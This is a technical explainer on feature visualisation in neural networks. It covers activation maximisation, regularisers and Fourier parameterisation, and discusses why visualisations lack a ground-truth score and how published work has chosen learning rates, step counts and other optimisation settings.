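# How to judge feature visualisations of neural networks, and how to choose their optimisation settings, without a ground truth

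## What is a feature visualisation, and what must be set to make one?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image computed to make one chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. The method, which many papers call activation maximisation, is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare it to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. An artificial network's output is a differentiable function of its input, so researchers don't have to try images one at a time. They can use calculus to find, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the response.

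*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) developed it into a method that works on a large image classifier, and much later work starts from that method.

### Units, activations and dataset examples

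An image network receives a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new array of numbers from the one before. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, and the outputs of one filter form a map called a channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 numbers. Channel 151 takes high values where a human or animal face appears, although the training labels include no class for faces.

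A unit is the part of the network that a researcher wants to visualise. It can be a neuron (one position in one channel), a whole channel, or a direction (a weighted combination of a layer's neurons). The unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel outputs one number per position, so researchers usually average or sum them. Directions matter because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Recent work often takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations using many candidate features, with only a few active at a time.

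The easiest way to study a unit is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the real images that activate the unit most, called dataset examples. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. People usually look at only the top nine images, which can also miss part of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images are all dog faces, but which also responds to flowers. The flowers are partly visible in the channel's synthetic images.

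Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis helps separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Photographs contain both, but an optimiser that starts from noise should add only patterns that raise the activation. Sometimes this clearly helps. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes a feature in an image generator whose dataset examples share no object or texture, only a diagonal layout that is easy to overlook. The optimised images for that feature showed repeated strokes from top left to bottom right. This is one well-chosen case, though, and it takes separate evidence to show that a given image faithfully reflects the unit's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Unlike optimisation, dataset examples also show what activates a unit weakly or moderately.

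### The objective and the loop

Write $x$ for the image, $a(x)$ for the unit's activation and $R(x)$ for a regulariser, here a penalty that is large when the image looks implausible. The researcher looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts against activation. Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term. They kept the image at a fixed overall magnitude instead, which stops the activation from rising merely because the pixel values grow.

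No formula gives $x^*$ for a deep network, so the search proceeds by small steps:

1. Start from an image $x_0$ of random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network and read off $a(x_t)$.
3. Run backwards (backpropagation) to get the gradient $g_t$, which holds one number per pixel value and gives the change in the objective for a small change in that value.
4. Move the image a little in the direction of the gradient.
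5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the activation stops rising.

This is the procedure that trains networks, with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In plain gradient ascent, step 4 is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, g_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The settings depend on one another, as a simple example shows. Take a unit with a linear response, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, and let the penalty be the squared length of the image, $R(x) = \|x\|^2$. With $\lambda = 0$, no best image exists, and the activation grows for as long as the loop runs. With $\lambda > 0$, the best image is $w / (2\lambda)$, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$ and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, that factor is 0.99, so 37% of the distance remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If $\eta\lambda$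 exceeds 1, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loop diverges. Real units are far from linear, but the effect of a given step count still depends on the learning rate, and the effect of a given learning rate still depends on the penalty weights.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of recent ones:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

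The momentum coefficient $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, $v$ builds up to $1/(1-\mu)$ times the gradient's size, so $\mu = 0.9$ makes the steps about ten times as long. Raising $\mu$ without lowering $\eta$ therefore raises the effective learning rate. When the gradient flips sign from step to step, its contributions mostly cancel.

Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second. A pixel with consistently tiny gradients therefore moves about as far per step as a pixel with huge ones, and the learning rate roughly sets that distance. Because the overall size of the gradient barely matters in Adam, a learning rate that suits plain ascent does not carry over. Adam also has two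 decay rates, one per average, which researchers commonly leave at their defaults. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports doing this.

### Why the unconstrained version produces noise

Without a regulariser, the optimisation loop increases the activation but produces an image that looks like static. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune maximised the class probabilities of an image classifier directly and quickly reached over 99.99% confidence for images that nobody could recognise. Yosinski and colleagues list the usual symptoms: extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (values that alternate rapidly from one pixel to the next), and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Olah and colleagues write that "even if you carefully tune learning rate, you'll get noise."

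The large number of pixels is part of the explanation. Near any image, a unit's activation changes roughly linearly with the pixel values. If the optimiser shifts every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, the activation rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 values, so shifts too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Nothing makes neighbouring pixels shift together, so the result looks like noise. The same mechanism produces adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that flip a classifier's answer.

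The architecture also contributes to the noise. Many layers shrink their input, either by skipping positions (strided convolution) or by merging neighbours (pooling), and each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back to the image. Olah and colleagues think this matters a good deal but say that they do not fully understand the noise. Consistent with this, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear images from early layers of their image generator without the full set of regularisers, and had trouble only with deeper layers, where the gradient has more layers to cross. It also matters that the network was never trained on such noisy images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, note that a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified outside the natural images it was trained on, and an unconstrained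 optimiser quickly produces images outside that range.

### Regularisers

All the remedies restrict the search to images that look more like real ones. Some restrict it more strongly than others, but a strong restriction can put things into the picture that have nothing to do with the unit.

**Penalties on pixels and frequencies.** The mildest remedy shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. To attack the high frequencies directly, a researcher can penalise the total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels:

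$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

or blur the image slightly after every update. Either way, genuine edges suffer along with the noise. Shrinking and blurring usually enter the loop as an operation $r$ on the image, not as a term in the objective, so that the update becomes $x \leftarrow r(x + \eta\, \partial a / \partial x)$ in the form Yosinski and colleagues use. This has a side effect that is easy to miss. The blur acts at full strength however small the step was, so lowering the learning rate makes the regularisation stronger. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* makes exactly this point about its own images.

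**Random transformations.** Before each forward pass, the optimisation loop shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it slightly or rescales it, using a new random amount each time. Over many steps, it maximises the average activation across these versions. This favours patterns that still produce a high activation when the image moves, such as an eye or a patch of fur, over patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations are very effective, especially with a frequency penalty.

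**Learned image priors.** An image prior is an assumption about what images look like. The regularisers above build in simple ones by hand; the alternative is to learn one from data. The researcher trains a generator $G$ that turns a short code $h$ into a realistic image, and then optimises the code:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big[\, a(G(h)) - \lambda R(h) \,\big]$$

Visualisations made with a generator are the most photorealistic and the hardest to interpret safely. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which visualises a model that predicts human brain activity, avoided generators because a face in the output might come from the generator's training on faces and not from the brain region under study. Starting the optimisation from a meaningful image instead of noise introduces a similar but weaker prior.

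**A decorrelated Fourier basis.** The last remedy changes the numbers that the optimiser adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform rewrites the pixels as one coefficient per wave. In photographs the slow waves carry most of the energy. So the optimiser works on a spectrum $s$, and the loop scales it down at high frequencies before converting it to pixels. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) gives an explicit version:

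$$x = \sigma\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \cdot \kappa)\big), \qquad \kappa(f) = \frac{1}{\max(f,\, f_{\min})^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, $\sigma$ squeezes the pixel values into the range 0 to 1, $f$ is the frequency, $f_{\min}$ is a floor of one over the longer side of the image, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the scaling falls. The gradient with respect to $s$ contains one factor of $\kappa$, and converting $s$ back to an image multiplies by another. Under plain gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$, a wave of ten times the frequency therefore grows a hundred times more slowly. Under Adam, which evens out gradient sizes, it grows about ten times more slowly. Colours need similar treatment because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training set and optimised along three uncorrelated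 colour axes.

Every image that was reachable before this change of basis is still reachable, but the change affects which of the many local maxima the optimisation loop reaches, and how soon. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also regularises it. The optimisation still seemed to be improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged. But with all other regularisers off, the new basis did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns.

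Later variants do restrict the search. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) holds the strength of every wave constant and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. Bladon and Bent made images of 256 by 256 pixels using only the waves that fit on a 64 by 64 grid. They also compared grey images with colour ones, which give the optimiser three times as many numbers to adjust. For a brain region that responds most strongly to faces, the predicted activation was almost identical (0.339 in grey, 0.343 in colour), but the colour image had a high-frequency pattern over the face.

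### Several images of one unit

Even a clean image can mislead on its own, because a unit may respond to several different things. Rerunning the loop from new noise often doesn't reveal the others. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised to get roughly the same pattern from most of them. Nguyen and colleagues note the same tendency in later networks.

Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images together and add a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image $a$ they compute a Gram matrix $G_a$, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together and ignores where, so it captures texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is then

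$$C = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\, \|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

which is highest when the matrices are least alike. The loop maximises $C$ together with the activations, and the researcher chooses its weight.

In one example, the single image had eyes and downward curves, so a viewer would have guessed that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon with fur-like colour and texture. But the pressure to differ can also produce features unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes. Nguyen and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody has a principled way to decide how different the images should be, or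 by which measure.

Other methods also aim for this variety. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) starts each run of the loop from the average of a different group of training photographs. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, search for a batch of images that all activate the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible.

### The same loop in 2026, and the full list of settings

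The optimisation loop has stayed the same since 2009, although the networks have changed a great deal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by removing noise from a compressed representation of them. They optimise that representation instead of pixels, starting from an image that the generator made with the target feature turned up. They otherwise use familiar components: Adam, random shifts and rotations, damping of high frequencies in the gradient, and penalties for implausible values.

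They also varied the settings systematically. At the smallest learning rate, the image had not converged after 100 or 200 steps. At the larger rates, 100 steps were enough, and running 1,000 or 2,000 added visible high-frequency artefacts. A mild total-variation penalty cleaned up the images of ordinary channels but washed out the structure in most of the sparse-autoencoder features they tested. The strongest random transformations reduced a scene of hills and trees to abstract colour.

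Unlike the others, one feature looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularisation but like clear cables under stronger transformations. Cables also appear in its dataset examples. The authors suggest that the regulariser helped the search escape a poor local maximum, and that it may also expose a different facet of the feature. Either way, the setting changed what the picture showed as well as how sharp it looked.

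| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Form of the target (neuron, channel or direction; for a class, its raw score or its probability) | Which response the image maximises. A class probability can rise because the other classes fall, so the raw score usually gives better images. |
| Starting image and random seed | Which local maximum the loop is likely to reach. |
| Representation of the image (pixels, Fourier spectrum, generator code) | Which changes are easy for the optimiser; with a generator, also which images are possible at all. |
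| Frequency scaling $\alpha$ and colour decorrelation | How slowly fine detail grows compared with coarse structure, and how natural the colours look. |
| Resolution and allowed range of pixel values | The finest detail possible, and whether extreme values can drive the activation. |
| Optimiser (plain ascent, momentum, Adam) | How the loop turns gradients into steps, and therefore what a given learning rate means. |
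| Learning rate $\eta$ | The size of each step. Too low leaves the starting image largely in place; too high overshoots. |
| Momentum $\mu$, or Adam's two decay rates | How long past gradients keep influencing the current step. |
| Number of steps or stopping rule | How far the optimisation goes. Too few leave it unfinished; too many can bring artefacts. |
| Penalty weights $\lambda$ (pixel size, total variation) | The trade between high activation and a smooth, moderate image. |
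| Blur width and how often to blur | How much fine detail survives, edges included. The effect grows as the learning rate falls. |
| Range of random shifts, rotations and rescalings | How robust a pattern must be to stay in the image. Too wide a range erases structure. |
| Schedule for any of the above | Whether coarse structure forms before fine detail. |
| Number of images and weight of the diversity term | How many facets of the unit can appear, and how much pressure there is towards artificial differences. |
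| Number of restarts and the rule for keeping one | Which result the reader sees. Erhan and colleagues kept the run with the highest activation. |

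## Why is there no standard score for these images?

Anyone who trains an image classifier also has to choose a learning rate and a number of steps. Researchers usually do this by setting aside some labelled photographs, training the classifier several times with different settings, and picking the settings that give the most correct answers on those photographs. This works because each photograph is labelled with the right answer, and because the classifier never trained on the photographs set aside, so it can't do well by memorising them.

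A visualisation of a hidden unit (one inside the network, not an output) has no known correct answer to compare it with. The face-responsive channel that Yosinski and colleagues described developed during training without anyone designing it, and they found out what it does by observing it. To mark a picture of that channel as right or wrong, a researcher would already need to know what the channel responds to, and would then have little reason to make the picture.

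Even an output unit's class name doesn't provide a ground truth for its image, because it describes what the unit should respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to. Nguyen and colleagues point out that images synthesised for the "bell pepper" output often contain several scattered pepper fragments but no whole pepper. This might be an artefact of optimising pixels one by one, or the network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which could be enough to classify peppers. In the second case, a picture of a whole pepper would be a less accurate guide to what the network had learned, even though it would match the label better.

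In another of their examples, they synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned one. The birdless images therefore reflected the network's behaviour accurately, but a score that checked whether they showed a bird would have failed every one of them.

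### Four things a score could measure

People who call a visualisation good can mean at least four different things:

- Activation reached: the number that the unit outputs for the image.
- Intelligibility: how readily a person can say what the image shows.
- Faithfulness: how well the image reflects what the unit responds to in the inputs that the network normally receives.
- Coverage: how much of everything the unit responds to appears somewhere in the image or set of images.

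Activation, intelligibility, faithfulness and coverage depend on different things, so there is no general reason for them to rise and fall together. Activation depends on the image and the unit. Intelligibility depends on the image and the viewer but not the unit, so a photograph of a dog is equally easy to read whichever unit it supposedly describes. Faithfulness also depends on ordinary inputs, because a unit can behave differently on photographs and synthetic images. Measuring coverage would require a full list of what excites the unit.

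Some images produce very high activations but look like static, so a high activation doesn't make an image intelligible. An image can also be intelligible and produce a high activation, yet misrepresent how the network works. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations show whatever pattern the builder chose, with no connection to how the network handles natural images. They also proved that feature visualisation can reliably explain only an extremely small set of functions. Explanations of language models can likewise be convincing but inaccurate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it describes the model accurately.

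Sometimes a single setting trades intelligibility against faithfulness to the model's reasoning, as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe in *VITAL*. Their method optimises an image until the activations it produces inside the network are distributed similarly to those from real photographs of the class, or from image patches that strongly excite the unit. It doesn't maximise the unit's activation. The method can also weight each internal activation by its relevance to the target unit. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted version shows only the parts that the network seems to use, mainly the cap. People also look at the stem, so the unweighted picture is easier to recognise.

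Viewers' confidence that they have understood a feature is also an unreliable guide. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features from six vision networks and rate their confidence. In a separate task, people clicked where a feature would be active in a new image. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, which came last on the clicking task. The differences in confidence were small (3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale), so this is weak evidence that confidence misleads, but better evidence that it carries little information.

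Coverage is also hard to score because nobody knows how many things a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit in a scene-recognition network that people had labelled as a detector of TV screens. Synthetic images suggested that it also detects the people on the screens. This improved coverage, but nobody can say whether the unit responds to anything else. Improving coverage can also lower the average activation, because the image with the highest activation often shows only one of the things a unit responds to, and images of the others activate it less.

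### Activation

Of the four, only activation can be read directly from the network. But the optimisation loop maximises activation, so choosing settings by it is like choosing a classifier's settings by its accuracy on its own training data.

A researcher who chose settings by activation alone would probably switch off regularisers such as random crops and added noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a method that optimises only the phases of the waves that make up an image, and tested it with its components removed one after another. On one image classifier, the full method reached a raw class score of 5.1. The score rose to 8.2 without random crops, and to 11.7 without added noise as well. The images also became less like real photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID),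 which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, rose from 211 to 325. For the older Fourier method, switching off the random transformations raised the class score from 3.2 to 12.4.

Comparing different units gives a similar answer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report the highest activation of several visualisations from their image generator and each unit's range in normal operation. Some of the units are raw channels and others are sparse-autoencoder features, which ideally have one meaning each.

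| Unit | Highest activation | Normal range | Ratio | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 14.3 | 3 to 5 | 2.9 to 4.8 | A mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
| Raw channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.3 to 4.7 | Butterfly-like shapes at one stage of image generation, noise at the two others |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature 9984 | 10.6 | 3 to 4 | 2.7 to 3.5 | Clear diagonal strokes at every stage examined |

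The absolute numbers aren't comparable, because raw channels and autoencoder features have different scales. The ratios are a bit more informative, but they overlap, and the clearest image has the lowest ratio. These units were chosen as illustrations, so the table can't establish a correlation in either direction. It does show that an image can activate a unit far above its normal level and still be hard to interpret.

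Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the optimiser found adversarial maxima for the raw channels, meaning inputs that exploit the network without showing anything meaningful. That seems right for the noise from channel 1214, but another explanation is hard to rule out for channel 25. Its dataset examples are all animals (dogs, cats and bears), so a jumble of animal parts might be a fairly accurate picture of what the channel responds to. The image would then be hard to read because the unit responds to several kinds of animal, and no choice of settings should fix that. Adjusting the regularisers until channel 25 produced a tidy cat would make the picture less accurate. This is a serious problem for any score based on intelligibility, since nobody can tell from the image alone whether the settings or the unit made it hard to read.

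High activation also doesn't show that an image is specific to the unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that strongly activates "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. The "impala" unit can even activate more strongly than the "hartebeest" unit, in which case the image may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

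Activation has some use as a minimum requirement. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study, another autoencoder feature gave clear human figures at two stages of generation, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At a third stage it reached only 1.8, and the result was a plain image much like the one the optimisation had started from. The very low value was a sign of a failed run, but a reader could learn little from the difference between 3.4 and 6.7. Activation can also be compared with that of ordinary photographs. An image that activates a neuron less than they do has failed at what it was optimised for, even if it looks good. Görgün and colleagues made this comparison for 90 hidden neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. On average, images from MACO and from the Fourier method activated these neurons less than the 50 photographs that excite each neuron most.

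### Realism

Realism is attractive as a score because realistic pictures are usually easy to read and a computer can compare synthetic images with photographs. The main objection, which Nguyen and colleagues raised in their 2019 survey, is that a stronger image prior increases the risk of a misleading picture, since a visible detail may come from the prior, the network under study, or both. Partly for this reason, they called for rigorous ways of evaluating visualisations.

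The objection applies to their own generator-based method, and they had looked into it. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the images that the generator produced for this classifier had the wrong colours too. This is reassuring about the generator, which turned out to be able to produce blurry and cut-up pictures as well as realistic ones. But it counts against using realism as a score, because a comparison with normal photographs would have penalised these images for colours that faithfully reflected what the classifier had learned.

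Fel and colleagues exclude every method with a learned image prior from their benchmark, because such methods would inevitably score higher on realism. A generator could even return a nice photograph unrelated to the unit and get an excellent score. They also warn that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature (one that the network relies on although it has no real connection to the class), and that their measures might then rate it lower. Excluding learned priors makes the comparison fairer, but realism still isn't evidence about the network.

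### Resemblance to dataset examples

Resemblance to the dataset examples is a poor score for a synthetic image, even though those examples really do activate the unit. A copy of one of the photographs would score perfectly, so there would be no point in running the optimisation.

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis separates the causes of a feature's activation from its correlates. If so, any success makes the image less like the photographs. A measure that compared objects or textures would presumably give the diagonal strokes of feature 9984 a low similarity score against all of its dataset examples, although the strokes make the layout those examples share easier to see.

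*VITAL* optimises its images towards reference photographs, so testing how closely they resemble photographs is circular and partly measures how well the optimisation worked. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. One task in their user study is also aligned with it, because people rated how well the image for a hidden neuron reflected the photo crops that activate it most, and the crops themselves would have received the highest ratings.

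A clear conflict with the photographs is still a reason to distrust a visualisation. Experiments can test whether synthetic images add anything in practice. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that dataset samples helped people about as much as synthetic images did.

### Does recent work claim to have a metric?

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues noted in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) that the field had no agreed definition of interpretability, and that most papers from the AI community included no user studies. In 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski still judged their images by eye, including during their sweep of the settings. They said this was because there is no accepted metric for human interpretability, and they left a quantitative study for later.

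Metrics for these images exist, but none is accepted as the standard. Fel and colleagues proposed three computed scores in 2023, all limited to output units, and said that none is sufficient alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same scores with the same caveat. Görgün and colleagues used several automatic measures and a study with 58 participants, but wrote that clearly defined metrics are "currently still amiss".

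Colin and colleagues come closest to disputing the claim that no metric exists. They call interpretability an independent, measurable dimension of a network's quality, and they measure it with hundreds of participants. But they score features rather than individual visualisations. Each participant saw a synthetic image together with nine photographs and nine heatmaps marking where the feature was active, and could have done well without looking at the synthetic image. Their method is a reasonable way to compare how understandable different networks' features are, which is some progress, but it doesn't show which of two visualisations of the same feature is better.

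Most researchers would presumably like a score for faithfulness, but even faithfulness is not a single quantity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines measures for a different kind of explanation, which assigns importance to parts of an input. It finds that the measures differ in which comparisons they make, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results. Anyone scoring a visualisation would similarly have to decide which images to test the unit on, what counts as a correct prediction from the picture, and whether strong responses matter more than weak ones.

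Fel and colleagues suggest reading several scores together, which is sensible when the scores agree, but they disagree in the ResNet-50 results of Görgün and colleagues. DeepInversion, an older method, beats *VITAL* on FID (36 against 59), and ResNet-50 itself assigns nearly all the images from both methods to the intended class. But CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, assigns 67% of the *VITAL* images to that class and only 30% of the DeepInversion ones. Someone has to decide how much each score counts, without labelled answers to tune those weights on.

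The same difficulty arose in choosing a single setting, image size. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 and at 1,024 pixels and found the larger images easier to read. On ResNet-50, however, the larger images did worse on all three measures, and the share that the network assigned to the intended class fell from 29% to 2%. They attributed their preference to a subjective impression and used the smaller size in their main comparison. They may well have been right, but they had no correct image with which to check whether their impression or the scores were wrong.

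## How do researchers choose the learning rate, step count and momentum?

Researchers mostly try some values and look at the pictures. They typically start with numbers from an earlier paper or a software library, run the optimisation loop on a few units, and change whichever settings seem wrong. Methods sections tend to give the final values without explaining them, so the best evidence about how people choose comes from appendices and passing remarks.

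### What published papers report

In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues searched over five regulariser settings: how much to shrink the pixel values at each step, how wide a blur to apply, how often to apply it, and two thresholds below which the loop sets unimportant pixels to zero. Too much of a single regulariser could make the optimisation fail or the image harder to read, and the regularisers worked better together. The team therefore made images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked through the results and kept four combinations.

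They picked these four to complement each other. One tends to give smooth images, another brings out fine detail, and another leaves only a sparse set of important regions. They considered the smooth one the best single choice and used it for all their examples of features from the different layers, but wrote that people can often learn more by looking at all four together.

The paper gives no learning rate or step count, so even the regulariser values it reports are hard to reuse. One of its four combinations shrinks the pixel values by 30% at every step. With a constant gradient, the values would level off at about 2.3 times the learning rate times the gradient, so a rate ten times higher would give ten times the contrast. The paper's preferred combination shrinks the values by only 0.01% per step. They would then level off at about 10,000 times the learning rate times the gradient, and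 a run of a few thousand steps would end well before that point.

*Feature Visualization* reports its settings more fully. Its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The article doesn't explain how its authors chose these numbers.

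A year later, in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) used Adam at the same rate on a very different network. It is a small classifier that tells two types of white blood cell apart in images of 78 by 78 pixels. They used Lucid, the library that accompanied *Feature Visualization*. They found the tuning "somewhat tedious" and built a browser-based interface to try objectives, regularisers and optimisation settings more quickly.

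Geirhos and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their step counts. They used Lucent, a similar library, and normally ran it for 512 steps. But for the six images in their opening figure they used 512, 512, 512, 6, 32 and 6 steps, because the images looked best at those counts. Running the last three for longer gave similar but oversaturated images. They add that "there is no principled way to determine the threshold" for stopping.

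Those last three images come from the network that they had rigged to show a picture of their choice, such as the *Mona Lisa*, which probably explains the low step counts. The rigged part is a single filter whose weights are the pixels of the chosen picture. Its response is roughly linear in the image, so its gradient hardly changes from step to step. Each step adds more of the same picture, and after a few steps a longer run mainly adds contrast. Ordinary units would need far more than 6 steps.

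The learning rate is easier to choose for image reconstruction than for maximising a unit's activation, because reconstruction has a target output to match. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) tried to reconstruct a photograph from the output it produces at one layer of a network. The optimisation starts from a noise image and reduces the difference between its output at that layer and the photograph's. Badger could therefore choose the learning rate by trying random values and keeping one that made this difference small.

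| Work | What the optimiser adjusts | Optimiser and learning rate | Steps | How the authors chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | Pixels | Plain gradient ascent; the paper gives no rate | The paper gives no count | Looked at images from 300 random combinations of regulariser settings and kept four |
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | Fourier spectrum with decorrelated colours | Adam, 0.05 | 2,560 | No explanation |
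| Webb and colleagues, 2018 | Fourier spectrum, without decorrelated colours | Adam, 0.05 | Generally more for deeper layers | Tuned by hand in an interface of their own |
| Badger, 2022 (reconstruction, not maximisation) | Pixels | Plain gradient descent, from about 1/2 for the first layer to 1/1,000 for the last | A fixed number per comparison | Random search for a rate that gives a small difference in outputs |
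| Geirhos and colleagues, 2023 | The library's image format, at 224 by 224 pixels | The appendix gives no rate | 512, but 6 or 32 for three images | Library default, with exceptions that looked better |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026 | Compressed representation inside an image generator | Adam, 0.05 | 100 | Compared images from a grid of rates and step counts |

The papers rarely treat momentum as a separate choice, and no recipe in the table includes a momentum coefficient. Adam has a form of momentum built in, with a decay rate that is usually 0.9, but the papers that use Adam give only the learning rate. The appendix by Geirhos and colleagues lists a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, but those values are for training a small classifier to tell photographs from visualisations, not for making the visualisations.

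### The 2026 sweep in full

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe their choices in the most detail. They tuned one group of settings at a time. Starting from a minimal baseline, they varied one group, compared the images by eye, and changed the baseline only when another value looked better. They did this separately for raw channels and for sparse-autoencoder features, in this order:

1. How strongly to turn up the target feature when the image generator makes the starting image.
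2. At which stages of image generation to turn it up.
3. Whether to start from that image or from random noise.
4. Whether to add fresh noise at each step, in the amount that the network expects at the chosen stage.
5. Whether to damp high frequencies in the gradient.
6. The learning rate and the number of steps, varied together.
7. The range of random shifts, rotations and rescalings.
8. The total-variation penalty.
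9. Two penalties that keep the compressed representation within its usual range of values.
10. How much to blur the gradient.

After the first of these sweeps, they kept only the six channels and six features with the most promising starting images. They tested the learning rate and step count on two of these channels (19 and 25) and two of these features (15 and 27). They tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, each with 100, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which makes 16 combinations per unit.

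For both kinds of unit, the lowest rate was generally too slow for short runs, and long runs at the two highest rates produced artefacts. Channel 19 showed clear hills and trees after 100 steps at either 0.05 or 0.1. It also showed a coherent structure after 1,000 steps at 0.01, so a slow rate can work if the run is long enough. For channel 25, the best combination was 0.05 with 100 steps. At 0.05, feature 15 gave clean diagonal strokes after 100 or 200 steps, and feature 27 gave clean flower patterns after 100.

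They settled on a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 steps for all their visualisations. Each took about a minute on one high-end graphics processor, so 2,560 steps would take roughly 25 minutes at the same speed.

Varying the learning rate and the step count together was a good decision, because one can compensate for the other. But the grid is too coarse to show where between 200 and 1,000 steps artefacts start to appear at a rate of 0.05. The sweep also covers only four units, already selected for their promising starting images, so it gives little evidence of how well the default suits units with less promising ones.

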